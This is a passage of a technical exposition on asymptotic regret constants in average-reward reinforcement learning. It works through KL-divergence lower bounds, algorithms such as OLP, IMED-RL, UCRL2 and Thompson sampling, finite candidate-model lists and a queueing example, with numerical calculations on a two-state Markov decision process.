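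In the running example, b becomes optimal in state 1 if it moves to state 2 with probability above 0.5. In state 2 it becomes optimal if it moves to state 1 with probability below 0.2:

| | b in state 1 | b in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of moving | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Evidence per try | KL(0.4‖0.5) = 0.0201 | KL(0.3‖0.2) = 0.0282 |
| Tries needed | 49.7 log T | 35.5 log T |
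| Regret | 7.09 log T | 5.07 log T |

The constant is 7.09 + 5.07 = 12.17 after rounding, which gives a regret of 168 at a million steps. Both states have the same gaps and the same distance of 0.1 to the threshold. State 2 adds less to the constant because a coin that lands heads 20 to 30 percent of the time is less noisy than one close to 50 percent, so each toss is more informative.

The constant would stay at 12.17 if the learner also had to learn the rewards, as long as it knew that they lie between 0 and 1. State 2 already gives the maximum reward. In state 1, b could make up its gap through reward alone if it gave a reward of 1 on one try in seven. But a learner that has seen only 0 there collects 0.154 units of evidence against this per try, nearly eight times the 0.0201 in the table. Combining a smaller reward with a smaller change in transitions would produce at least as much evidence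 per try as changing the transitions alone.

Some suboptimal pairs contribute nothing to the constant. Suppose state 2 had a third action with a known reward of 0.5. Even if it always led back to state 2, its reward plus next bias would be 0.5 + 10/7 = 1.93, which is below the 2.14 that action a achieves. No transition probabilities can make this action optimal, so the learner doesn't need log T tries of it. Pesquerel and Maillard (*IMED-RL*, 2022) call a suboptimal pair critical if some allowed distribution would make it optimal, and only critical pairs enter the sum.

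Knowing which transitions are possible can also remove a state-action pair's contribution to the constant. Suppose instead that the third action in state 2 pays 1 but always leads to state 1. Its gap is 8/7. A learner that doesn't know the action always leads there must rule out that it does so with probability below 0.2. Each observed move to state 1 provides log 5 = 1.61 units of evidence against this, so the action adds (8/7)/1.61 = 0.71 to the constant. The action adds nothing if the learner knows it can lead only to state 1.

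The sum also grows with the number of states, even when the extra states are meaningless. Suppose each state of the running example comes in ten copies that behave identically, and every move lands on a random copy of its destination. The gain, the bias span and the gaps are unchanged. But there are now twenty suboptimal pairs, and the learner can't assume that copies behave alike, so it has to test each pair separately. The constant is therefore ten times as large, about 122. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) describe this scaling with the number of states times the number of actions as the major drawback of bounds for unstructured tables in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*.

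### A simpler ceiling on the constant

Kinf(x) depends on every transition probability at x, so it is hard to tell from the exact constant how difficult a typical environment is. Ok and colleagues bound the constant by a simpler expression in the bias span and the minimum gap.

For a new distribution to make x optimal, it must raise the reward plus the expected next bias by more than Δ(x). Let d be the larger of two distances, one between the old and new reward distributions and one between the old and new transition distributions, each measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean reward can rise by at most d/2, and the expected next bias by at most sp × d/2. Hence

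Δ(x) < (sp + 1) d / 2

Pinsker's inequality bounds the KL divergence from below by half the squared distance, so each try yields at least d²/2 > 2Δ(x)²/(sp + 1)² units of evidence. Dividing the gap by this evidence gives at most (sp + 1)²/(2Δ(x)) per pair. Summing over at most SA pairs, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, gives

regret constant ≤ (sp + 1)² S A / (2 × minimum gap)

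Ok and colleagues have 2 where this version has 1/2, because they leave out the two factors of 1/2 in the first step.

In the running example, their upper bound is 330 and the tighter one is 83. Much of the slack comes from the +1, which allows for unknown rewards. With known rewards the +1 drops out, and each of the two suboptimal pairs contributes at most sp²/(2Δ) = 7.14, so the total is at most 14.3, close to the true value of 12.17.

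The ceiling can be much looser when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where Pinsker's inequality is weak. Suppose an action succeeds 1 percent of the time and would need to succeed 11 percent of the time to be optimal. Each try yields 0.081 units of evidence, about four times the 0.02 that the inequality guarantees. The ceiling also treats every state-action pair as if it were critical and had the smallest gap.

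### Algorithms that aim at the constant

Burnetas and Katehakis gave the first algorithm that attains the constant. *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2008) simplified it into OLP. IMED-RL, from Pesquerel and Maillard, builds on a different bandit algorithm. UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), has a weaker logarithmic guarantee but needs fewer assumptions.

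| Algorithm | Environments | What the learner knows | Guaranteed constant in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnetas and Katehakis | ergodic | rewards and which transitions are possible | 12.17 |
| OLP | ergodic | rewards | 14.29 |
| IMED-RL | ergodic | an upper bound on each reward | 12.17 |
| UCRL2 | communicating | that rewards lie between 0 and 1 | about 2.2 million |

The Burnetas–Katehakis algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and solves the Bellman equation of the estimated environment, which gives an estimated bias. For each action in the current state, it then computes an index. This is the largest value of reward plus expected next bias over all transition distributions q with

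KL(p̂‖q) ≤ (log t) / N

where p̂ is the estimated distribution, t the current step and N the number of tries of that action in that state. The algorithm plays the action with the highest index.

If the estimates are accurate, b in state 1 keeps a higher index than a as long as a success probability above 0.5 lies within the allowed distance. This holds until N = (log t)/0.0201, the number of tries in the lower bound. Optimism is therefore enough to reach the best constant when entries are independent, as it was for independent arms.

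The index is optimistic about the action in question but doesn't adjust the estimated bias for error. A bad estimate in one state can therefore distort decisions in all the others. To prevent this, the algorithm solves the Bellman equation using only actions it has tried often enough. In OLP, the threshold is (log n)² tries, where n is the number of visits to the state. Because (log n)² eventually exceeds any multiple of log n, suboptimal actions drop out and the best ones stay in. If every action that looks optimal in the current state is about to fall below the threshold, OLP plays one of them.

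OLP replaces the KL condition with a limit of √(2 (log t)/N) on the sum of absolute differences in probability, so the index is the solution of a small linear program. By Pinsker's inequality, the new set of distributions contains the old one, so OLP is more optimistic and tries bad actions for longer. In the running example, the sum of absolute differences between b's true distribution and the nearest one that makes it optimal is 0.2 in both states. OLP's guarantee is therefore 2 × (1/7)/0.2² = 7.14 in each state, or 14.29 in total, which is 17 percent above the optimum. For the action that succeeds 1 percent of the time and would need 11 percent to be optimal, OLP's guarantee would be about four times the optimal constant. However, OLP doesn't require knowing which transitions are possible, and its bound has a simpler proof.

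Pesquerel and Maillard criticise the 1997 algorithm because its set of well-tried actions is sometimes empty in some states, so it works well only once t is large. The rule in OLP has the same weakness. If the learner has visited a state ten times and tried each of two actions five times, neither action counts as well tried, because five is less than (log 10)² = 5.3.

IMED-RL instead compares the number of times an action has been tried with the squared logarithm of that number for the most-tried action in the same state. Here the threshold is (log 5)² ≈ 2.6, and both actions qualify. The most-tried action always qualifies, because a positive whole number is larger than the square of its logarithm.

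IMED-RL uses the index

N × K̂ + log N

and plays the action with the lowest value. K̂ is the estimated Kinf, the evidence per try against the action being at least as good as the one that currently looks best. For the latter, K̂ is 0. The index comes from a simple rule. After N tries, the probability that an action is still the best one is roughly e^(−N K̂), and its share of the plays in that state should be at least that large. Taking logarithms turns the rule into the condition that the index must be at least the logarithm of the number of visits to the state. The algorithm plays the action that is closest to violating the condition, or violates it most.

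Suppose the learner has tried action a 1,000 times and action b 40 times in state 1, and its estimates happen to be exact. The index of a is log 1,000 = 6.9, and the index of b is 40 × 0.0201 + log 40 = 4.5. IMED-RL plays b because its index is lower, and keeps playing it until it has tried b about 110 times. IMED-RL has no exploration parameter to tune, and each step takes on the order of S²A operations, mostly to solve the Bellman equation.

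Pesquerel and Maillard prove that the regret of IMED-RL is at most the optimal constant times log T plus a term of order (log T)^(10/11). IMED-RL is therefore optimal as T goes to infinity, but the bound is not very informative at realistic horizons. At a million steps, log T is 13.8 and (log T)^(10/11) is 10.9, so the second term could be as large as the first. If rewards have known lower and upper bounds, the second term becomes a constant, though they don't compute its size.

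In practice the algorithm has lower regret than the limit suggests. With exact estimates over a million steps of the running example, the index rule would try b about 335 times in state 1 and 279 times in state 2, while the formula (log T)/Kinf gives 686 and 490. The regret would be about 88 instead of 168. The difference comes from the log N in the index, which makes the algorithm stop trying b earlier by an amount of order log log T. Garivier and colleagues describe this kind of correction for bandits.

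Experiments are consistent with this calculation. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* includes runs of IMED-RL and a posterior sampling method on two MDPs, a textbook maintenance problem and an engine-replacement model fitted to fleet data. Both algorithms stayed below the asymptotic limit at the horizons tested. The constant is therefore a poor benchmark for comparing algorithms over a few thousand or a million steps, and is more useful for comparing classes of environments.

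Pesquerel and Maillard also compared IMED-RL with UCRL3, a successor to UCRL2, with PSRL, a version of Thompson sampling for MDPs, and with Q-learning. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which moving right means swimming against a current. The left end gives a reward of 0.05 and the right end 0.999. IMED-RL had the lowest regret both in the standard version, which is not ergodic, and in a version made ergodic by replacing the chosen action with a random one with probability 0.001.

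The guarantee covers only the second version, where it may take effect very late. A learner that always swims left will eventually reach the right end, but only after a run of lucky random actions, so the fraction ρ in the lower bound is tiny. Both versions test how well the algorithm handles hard-to-reach states, which the ergodic theory largely leaves out.

### UCRL2 and its two bounds

UCRL2 is optimistic about the whole environment, rather than about one action at a time as the index algorithms are. At the start of each phase, it forms a confidence set of all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to its estimates, and finds the policy with the highest gain in any of them. It does this with ordinary dynamic programming, except that for each action it moves as much probability as the confidence set allows from the lowest-value states to the highest-value state.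 It then follows that policy until the number of tries of some state-action pair has doubled, so the number of phases grows only logarithmically with T.

The bounds for UCRL2 depend on the diameter D, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when using the fastest policy for each pair of states. In the running example, going from 1 to 2 takes 2 steps on average with a, and going from 2 to 1 takes 10/3 steps with b, so D = 10/3. The diameter is finite in every communicating environment, even one that isn't ergodic. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, D is at least the bias span.

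Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 D S √(A T log(T/δ))

for every T above 1. They also prove that for any algorithm, and for large enough S, A, D and T, some MDP forces an expected regret of at least 0.015 √(D S A T). Apart from constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(D S). Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, later gave a tractable algorithm with regret of order √(sp S A T), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate in terms of the bias span.

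The logarithmic bound for UCRL2 follows from the same analysis as its square-root bound. A phase is bad if its average regret per step exceeds some ε, and L is the total number of steps in bad phases. The regret in those steps is at least εL. The square-root argument, applied to these phases alone, bounds it above by about 34 D S √(L A log(T/δ)). Together these bounds imply that L is at most 34² D² S² A log(T/δ)/ε². Substituting this into the upper bound shows that the regret in bad phases is at most 34² D² S² A log(T/δ)/ε.

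A suboptimal policy loses at least g per step in the long run, where g is the difference in gain between the best and second-best policies. If ε is small enough compared with g, a good phase must therefore follow an optimal policy, unless it is too short for its average to settle. This leads to an expected regret of at most

34² D² S² A (log T) / g

plus terms that don't depend on T, which cover the short phases.

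In the running example g = 5/7 − 2/3 = 1/21, a third of the action gap, because the second-best policy spends a third of its time in state 1, where it plays b. The constant is 1,156 × 11.1 × 4 × 2 × 21, or about 2.2 million. Regret in this environment can't exceed about T/7, and the logarithmic bound stays above that limit until T reaches roughly 300 million. With δ = 0.05, the square-root bound falls below T/7 at about 110 million steps, and the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two at about 800 million.

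Most of the factor between 12.17 and 2.2 million comes from the proof, but UCRL2 also explores more than it needs to. After N tries, its confidence set allows transition distributions whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most √(14 S log(2At/δ)/N). For b to look worse than a in state 1, this sum has to fall below 0.2, which takes at least 700 log(4t/δ) tries, while the lower bound requires about 50 log T.

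Unlike the bounds for algorithms with better constants, UCRL2's logarithmic bound holds at every T and doesn't require ergodicity. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the asymptotic bounds for OLP and the Burnetas–Katehakis algorithm hide an additive term exponential in the number of states, much like the delay that Simchowitz and Jamieson note for some classical bounds.

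## A finite list of candidate environments

Sometimes the learner knows that the true MDP is one of a few fully specified candidates. For example, a technician may know that a machine is one of three models and have the data sheet for each, but not know which one it is.

The obvious approach is to follow the optimal policy for the maximum likelihood estimate, the candidate that gives the observed transitions the highest probability, until the estimate changes. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, proved that the estimate converges to a candidate that matches the true transition probabilities for the actions its own optimal policy takes, though it can still be wrong about every action that policy avoids.

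The running example illustrates this with two candidates on the list, "Low" and "High". They differ only in the probability that action b leads from state 1 to state 2, which is 0.4 in Low and 0.6 in High. All other entries are as before. In Low, the optimal policy plays a in both states and has gain 5/7. In High, it plays b in state 1 and a in state 2, and has gain 0.6/0.8 = 3/4.

Suppose High is the true environment and the learner initially believes it is. Each time b leads to state 2, the likelihood ratio of High to Low is multiplied by 1.5, and each time b fails, it is divided by 1.5. Once failures outnumber successes, Low is more likely and the learner switches to a. Both candidates give the same probabilities for a, so later observations cannot change the ratio. The learner plays a forever and loses 3/4 − 5/7 = 1/28 per step, or about 36,000 over a million steps. The probability that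 failures ever outnumber successes, and so that this happens, is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) recount in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that Mandl avoided such failures in 1974 by requiring any two candidates to differ at every state-action pair. Low and High don't meet this condition because they differ at only one of the four pairs.

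### Biasing the estimate towards high rewards

The learner can get stuck on a candidate that is too pessimistic, but never on one that is too optimistic. If its estimate settles on a candidate, that candidate and the true environment have the same rewards and transitions under the candidate's optimal policy. That policy therefore has the same gain in both, and the best gain in the true environment is at least as high. If Low were the true environment and the learner believed High, it would play b and discover the error.

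Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, corrected for this by favouring candidates with a high optimal gain. Their method multiplies each candidate's likelihood by an increasing function of its gain, raised to a power α(t) that must grow without limit but more slowly than t. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain for linear systems why this bias is enough when the list is finite. A wrong candidate's log-likelihood can exceed that of the true environment by only a bounded amount, so a bias that keeps growing eventually outweighs the excess. If a candidate gives the wrong transition probabilities under the policy in use, the evidence against it grows in proportion to t and eventually outweighs the slower-growing bias.

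Kumar and Becker's guarantee concerns the long-run average reward, so it implies only that regret grows more slowly than T. Mete and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for a version that adds α(t) times the gain to the log-likelihood, with α(t) proportional to log t. Their theorem covers a table with independent entries rather than a finite list, and it assumes the learner knows which transitions are possible. Its constant grows with the eighth power of the number of states and the inverse cube of the smallest policy gap. In their simulations on three MDPs, the method had lower regret than UCRL2 and a variant of Thompson sampling.

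For Low and High we can work out how strong the bias should be, assuming that the learner updates its estimate at every step. The gains differ by 1/28, so with α(t) = κ log t the learner keeps trying b until the evidence for Low exceeds (κ/28) log t. If κ is slightly above 28, regret is bounded when High is true, and when Low is true the learner tries b slightly more than 12.3 log T times. Mete and colleagues used κ = 10 in their simulations, which would be too weak here. With that value, when High is true, the evidence for Low passes the threshold around time t with probability of about t^(−0.36), and the learner then plays a for a stretch of order t. Regret grows roughly like T^0.64, so the algorithm is not consistent on this list. The theorem requires κ above 1,680 when Low is true, which leads to 60 times as much exploration as necessary. The theorem also sets κ from the smallest policy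 gap, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

Forced exploration is another remedy. The scheme in *Minimizing the learning loss in adaptive control of Markov chains* (published online in 2016) occasionally plays a randomised policy, estimates the parameter from those steps alone, and otherwise acts on the estimate. The probability of a wrong estimate falls exponentially with the number of forced steps, so slightly more than log T of them are enough. Regret is then of order log T times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

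### Each policy as a test

For a finite list, Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989) derived the smallest possible constant in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains*. They proved a lower bound for all consistent algorithms and constructed a scheme that attains it for every candidate.

Their approach treats each stationary policy π as a test, much like an arm of a bandit. The test has a cost per step, the policy gap g − g(π). It also has an information rate against each rival M′, which is the evidence per step that π yields in the long run:

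I(π, M′) = Σ over s of μ(s) KL(s, π(s); M‖M′)

Here M is the true candidate and μ(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s. Gopalan and Mannor (2015), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, call this the marginal KL divergence and use it to analyse Thompson sampling, which can also run on a finite list. For ergodic environments, the regret constant is the solution of

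minimise Σ over π of n(π) (g − g(π)), with every n(π) ≥ 0

subject to Σ over π of n(π) I(π, M′) ≥ 1 for every confusing M′ on the list

The learner plays policy π for n(π) log T steps. When the list of candidate environments is finite, choosing n(π) to minimize regret is a linear program with one constraint for each confusing environment on the list.

Now let Low be the truth. High is its only rival, and it is confusing because it differs from Low only in what b does in state 1. The four policies compare as follows:

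| Policy | Share of time in state 1 | Cost per step | Evidence per step against High | Regret if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | 2/7 | 0 | 0 | never rules out High |
| b in state 1 only | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.0270 | 1.76 log T |
| b in state 2 only | 3/8 | 0.089 | 0 | never rules out High |
| b in both states | 3/7 | 0.143 | 0.0348 | 4.11 log T |

The regret constant is therefore 1.76, compared with 12.17 for independent entries. Playing b in both states gives evidence faster, because the process is in state 1 more often, but it adds three times as much regret per step. Over a million steps, the best test takes about 511 steps and adds 24 to the regret.

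The constant falls for two reasons. The learner already knows what b does in state 2, which removes 5.07 from the old total. In state 1, the learner has to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 instead of from 0.5, which takes about a quarter of the tries and reduces 7.09 to 1.76. The constant also no longer grows with the number of states. If every state came in ten identical copies and High changed b in all copies of state 1, trying b in any copy would provide evidence against High, so the constant would still be 1.76.

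According to Boone and Maillard, the original scheme plays a policy until the process returns to its starting state, which makes the blocks comparable to independent pulls of an arm. Under the policy that plays b only in state 1, a block starting in that state lasts three steps on average and has an expected regret of 3 × 1/21 = 1/7, which equals the action gap of the single use of b in the block. The policy-wise constant agrees with the one computed from state-action pairs whenever the environment is ergodic.

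*Optimal Strategies for a Class of Sequential Control Problems with Precedence Relations* (Chan, Fuh and Hu, 2006) adapts the method to scheduling jobs in successive groups, where the learner can't return to a group it has left. The learner first estimates the parameter in fewer than order log T steps. It then runs the experiments that the minimisation prescribes for that estimate, and finishes with likelihood-ratio tests. The estimation phase is short enough to leave the constant unchanged, but long enough that the learner rarely plans its experiments for the wrong candidate.

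A rival that differs from the truth in more places can be easier to rule out. Suppose that under High, b also led from state 2 back to state 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. Each try of b in state 2 would then give 0.154 units of evidence, almost twice as much as a try in state 1, for the same regret of 1/7. The learner would test b only in state 2, and the constant would fall to 0.93. If the two changes belonged to two separate rivals, the learner would have to run both tests, and the constant would be 1.76 + 0.93 = 2.69.

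### When optimal play rules out every rival

If no rival is confusing, the program has no constraints and the constant is 0. This happens when every rival either shares an optimal policy with the true environment or differs from it at some state-action pair that optimal play keeps visiting. The learner then collects all the evidence it needs while acting optimally.

Suppose action a in state 1 also differs in the rival, leading to state 2 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. Action b still leads there with probability 0.6, so the rival has a different optimal policy. But a learner that always plays a spends 2/7 of its time in state 1 and collects KL(0.5‖0.55) = 0.0050 units of evidence on each visit. For T = 1,000,000, it collects log T units in about 9,600 steps without adding regret.

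The constant is 0, and regret is bounded, even if the learner always acts on the most likely candidate. Both actions in state 1 now distinguish the candidates, so the learner can't keep acting on the wrong one forever. After n visits to state 1, the wrong candidate is at least as likely as the true one with probability at most 0.99875^n, where 0.99875 is the sum of √(p p′) over the two outcomes of action a. Summing over n gives at most about 800 expected wrong choices. Each adds 1/7 to the regret, so expected regret is at most about 114 for every T.

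A constant of 0 doesn't always help at realistic horizons. If the rival gave a probability of 0.501 to action a, the constant would still be 0, but optimal play over a million steps would yield only 0.57 units of evidence, out of the 13.8 needed. Until T reaches about 30 million, the learner has to rely largely on b for evidence, as if the rival didn't differ on a.

The constant also depends on which candidate is true. With the original list, it is 1.76 if Low is true. If High is true, it is 0, because optimal play in High uses b in state 1. Chan and colleagues describe a similar bandit case, due to Feldman (1962), in which the learner knows the success probabilities of two arms but not which probability belongs to which arm. Regret in that case is bounded.

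### True models off the list, and too many policies

All of this requires the true model to be on the list. Suppose the list gives 0.4 and 0.7 as the possible success probabilities of b in state 1, and the true value is 0.55, which makes b better than a. The outcomes of b still favour 0.4 over 0.7 by an average of 0.004 units of log-likelihood per try, so more data strengthen the wrong conclusion. The learner settles on a and loses about 19,000 in reward over a million steps. A finer list would reduce this risk, and Graves and Lai replaced the list with a compact set of parameters.

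Even with the right model on the list, testing policies one by one can take a very long time. The queue with 21 states and 2 actions has 2^21 stationary policies, about 2.1 million, but only 42 state-action pairs. Boone and Maillard criticise the 1989 scheme for its enormous burn-in phase, which does not appear in the asymptotic constant. Index algorithms such as that of Burnetas and Katehakis avoid this by comparing actions within each state.

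### Counting mistakes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Polynomial Learning Rate in Parameterized Models*, Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin consider only the candidates' optimal policies, which avoids the search through policies. They use discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, with γ below 1. At each step, their parameter-elimination algorithm finds the remaining candidate with the highest value from the current state and plays its optimal action. It removes a candidate once its log-likelihood is more than log(3(N − 1)/δ) below that of the most likely candidate, where N is the length of the list and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

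Their bound concerns the number of mistakes. A step is a mistake if the expected discounted reward of the algorithm's play from then on is more than ε below the best possible from the current state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of mistakes over an infinite run is at most

1000 N log(4R/(ε(1 − γ))) log(3N/δ) R³ / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

where R is the largest reward. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Its size is discouraging, though: with two candidates, R = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it allows 57 trillion mistakes. The growth in proportion to N is unavoidable in general. If exactly one of N slot machines pays better than the rest, a learner may have to try all of them.

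Long lists often come from combining several unknowns. Three unknown rates with ten possible values each give 1,000 candidates. Dyagilev and colleagues show that if the learner can observe each part of the system separately, for instance arrivals and completed services in a network of queues, it can eliminate values of each rate independently of the others. The bound then grows with the total length of the three lists, 30, instead of the number of combinations.

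Unlike regret, the mistake count leaves out shortfalls smaller than ε and counts all larger ones equally. It also measures each step from the state the learner has reached, so the harm from moving to a poor state isn't counted again later. Like other guarantees that allow a failure with probability δ, its bound can stay finite where expected regret must grow like log T.

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm discards a candidate when the evidence against it exceeds log 60 = 4.1. If Low is true, discarding High takes about 55 tries of b on average and adds about 8 to the regret, however large T is. If High is true, the algorithm discards it with probability at most 1/60 and then loses 1/28 per step forever. This can increase the expected regret by up to about 600 over a million steps, and the increase is proportional to T. Setting δ = 3/T raises the threshold to log T. In Low, the algorithm then needs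 about 12.3 log T tries of b, so the constant is again 1.76.

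## A queue governed by a few shared parameters

An arrival rate can be any number in an interval, so a finite list of candidate rates will usually omit the true one. Gopalan and Mannor analysed a version of Thompson sampling that works with the whole interval, and a queue is their leading example.

### What one step of a queue reveals

Take again the queue with room for 20 customers, with the arrival rate as the only unknown. Slow service finishes a customer with probability 0.3 per step and fast service with probability 0.8. The table compares a true arrival rate of 0.5 with a rival rate of 0.6, for a queue that is neither empty nor full:

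| Change in queue length | Slow, rate 0.5 | Slow, rate 0.6 | Fast, rate 0.5 | Fast, rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| No change | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| One more | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

One step of slow service yields 0.0113 units of evidence against the rival, and one step of fast service yields 0.0144. A manager who could see each arrival and service would get 0.0204. Queue length alone provides less evidence because it stays the same both when nothing happens and when an arrival and a service coincide.

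Each type of service gives the same evidence per step at every queue length between empty and full, so evidence from different lengths adds up. When T is a million steps, collecting the required log T units of evidence takes about 1,200 steps of slow service or 960 of fast service.

### Thompson sampling in cycles

The algorithm of Gopalan and Mannor, TSMDP, starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters. The prior is only a tool. The true environment is fixed, and the analysis does not assume that anyone drew it from the prior. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

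1. Draw a parameter at random from the current distribution.
2. Compute the policy with the highest gain for that parameter.
3. Play this policy until the process returns to the start state, for example an empty queue.
4. After each transition, multiply the weight of every parameter by the probability it gave to that transition, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

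For instance, if the queue grows by one under slow service, the weight of rate 0.6 relative to rate 0.5 is multiplied by 0.42/0.35 = 1.2. If the queue shrinks by one, the relative weight is multiplied by 0.8. The weights change at every step, but the algorithm uses them only at the next draw.

These cycles work like the blocks of the 1989 scheme for finite lists, but in practice they can be far too long. Suppose the algorithm draws a low arrival rate, for which slow service is optimal at every queue length, while the true rate is 0.5. Customers arrive faster than slow service can handle them, so the queue fills up. Emptying it takes more than 50 million steps on average, so in a run of a million steps the algorithm would almost certainly never draw a new rate. Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this problem by ending a cycle when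 it becomes longer than the previous one, or when the number of tries of some state-action pair has doubled.

### How fast a rival loses its weight

The proof uses the information rate defined for finite lists, which is a KL divergence weighted by how often a policy visits each state. Here θ* is the true parameter, and D(π, θ) is the information rate of policy π against an alternative parameter θ.

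After the algorithm has played each policy π for V(π) steps, the likelihood of θ relative to θ* is roughly

exp( − Σ over π of V(π) D(π, θ) )

Gopalan and Mannor draw two conclusions from this approximation, which are easiest to see when the list of candidate parameters is finite. The weight of the true parameter stays above a fixed positive level, so the algorithm plays the optimal policy in at least a fixed fraction of the cycles. And once the weight of a wrong parameter falls below 1/T, the algorithm draws it less than once, on average, in the remaining steps.

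Rivals therefore fall into two groups. If the optimal policy yields evidence against a rival θ, the weight of θ shrinks exponentially with time, and the algorithm draws it only a bounded number of times. Otherwise, only suboptimal play can reduce the weight, and the algorithm has to collect log T units of evidence that way. The rivals in this second group are the confusing environments of the lower bound.

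### The constant as a longest path

The main theorem of Gopalan and Mannor bounds the number of steps on which the algorithm's action differs from the optimal one. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number is at most

B + C log T

for every T above some threshold. B depends on δ, on the environment and on the prior, but not on T.

C depends on how many steps the algorithm spends under each suboptimal policy, counted in units of log T. All counts start at zero and may grow in any order. A policy's count freezes when the evidence against every hidden rival that would make this policy optimal has reached one unit. C is the largest total that any order can produce by the time all counts have frozen, multiplied by a factor for the prior and another factor that can be arbitrarily close to 1.

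The theorem uses the largest total because the order depends on random draws, which the proof doesn't track. This can be pessimistic. Suppose policy 1 yields 0.02 units per step against each of two rivals, while policy 2 yields 0.02 units against rival 2 and nothing against rival 1. Policy 1 is optimal for rival 1, and policy 2 is optimal for rival 2. An algorithm that played only policy 1 would eliminate both rivals in 50 log T steps. On the longest path, policy 2 comes first and takes 50 log T steps to eliminate rival 2. Policy 1 then takes another 50 log T steps to eliminate rival 1, so C is 100.

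Thompson sampling stays much closer to 50. Each step under policy 2 reduces the weight of rival 2 but not that of rival 1, so policy 2 is soon drawn less often than policy 1. If the rivals start with equal weight and the evidence accumulates at its average rate, policy 2 gets about 50 log(1 + log T) steps. Over a million steps, about 830 are under wrong policies, compared with 1,380 on the longest path.

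The theorem needs finitely many states and actions, known rewards, and five further assumptions:

- Under every policy that is optimal for some parameter in the prior, the process keeps returning to the start state.
- No single transition can carry unlimited evidence. This excludes, for example, a candidate that rules out a transition the true environment allows.
- The true environment has only one optimal policy. Gopalan and Mannor make this assumption for convenience.
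- As long as the observed transition frequencies stay close to their expected values, the probability of drawing a parameter with the right optimal policy stays above a fixed floor.
- The prior puts enough weight near the true parameter. As the data narrow down the region of plausible parameters, the prior weight of that region must not shrink faster than a power of the number of cycles.

### What the prior adds

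The factor for the prior comes from the last assumption. If the parameter comes from a finite list, its true value has a fixed prior weight and the factor is 1. If it comes from a continuous range, no single value has any weight, and the weight near the truth is spread over a region that narrows as data accumulate.

After k cycles, the data can determine each parameter to within about 1/√k. With p parameters, the prior weight of the region that still fits the data shrinks like k^(−p/2). A rival's share of the posterior is its weight divided by this total. To bring that share below 1/T, the rival's likelihood must fall to about T^(−1−p/2), which takes 1 + p/2 times as much evidence as a fall to 1/T.

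Only parameters that optimal play reveals count towards p, because the learner collects too little data on the others for the region to narrow much. Gopalan and Mannor work out a case of the same form as the running example, with two states, two actions and four independent transition probabilities under a uniform prior. In this case optimal play reveals two of the four probabilities, so the factor is 1 + 2/2 = 2.

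Thompson sampling doesn't always need this extra evidence. For the bandit with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, one parameter counts, and the theorem allows 1.5 × 49 log T = 74 log T pulls of the worse arm. But Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors, the number is 49 log T, as in the Lai–Robbins bound. The proof for MDPs is looser because it assigns the whole set of rivals the likelihood of the most likely one. This leaves out the weight that the set loses as pulls of the better arm determine its mean more precisely.

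### When several policies expose the same rival

A second theorem of Gopalan and Mannor measures the saving from shared parameters. Let N be the number of policies that are optimal for at least one parameter, including the truly optimal one. Suppose that for every hidden rival, at least L of the suboptimal policies yield evidence against it at a rate of at least Δ, and that each policy yields evidence at this rate against its own hidden rivals. Leaving out the factor for the prior and a factor of 2, the theorem states

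C ≤ (N − L) / Δ

When the last hidden rival is ruled out, the evidence against it is one unit, so the L policies that provide this evidence have run for at most 1/Δ in total. Each of the other N − 1 − L suboptimal policies has run for at most 1/Δ, so all the suboptimal policies together have run for at most (N − L)/Δ.

In the queue with room for 20 customers, the natural policies switch to fast service once the queue reaches a certain length. There are 22 such policies, including always and never using fast service. If every policy exposed only its own rivals, L would be 1 and the bound would be 21/Δ. When only the arrival rate is unknown, every policy exposes every rival, so L is 21 and the bound is 1/Δ. Gopalan and Mannor conclude that the constant for such a queue doesn't grow with the number of states or policies, whereas the bound for UCRL2 grows with the square of the number of states.

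A stronger claim is possible for this queue. The optimal policy is among the policies that expose every rival, so no rivals are hidden. The constant in the lower bound is then 0, and by the argument for exposed rivals the algorithm makes a bounded number of wrong draws, with high probability. The arrival rate affects how long the learner takes to stop making wrong draws. If the nearest rate with a different optimal policy is 0.6, optimal play collects log T units within about 1,200 steps for T = 1,000,000. If it is 0.51, optimal play needs more than 100,000 steps, although the wrong policy then also adds less regret per step.

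### One shared parameter in the running example

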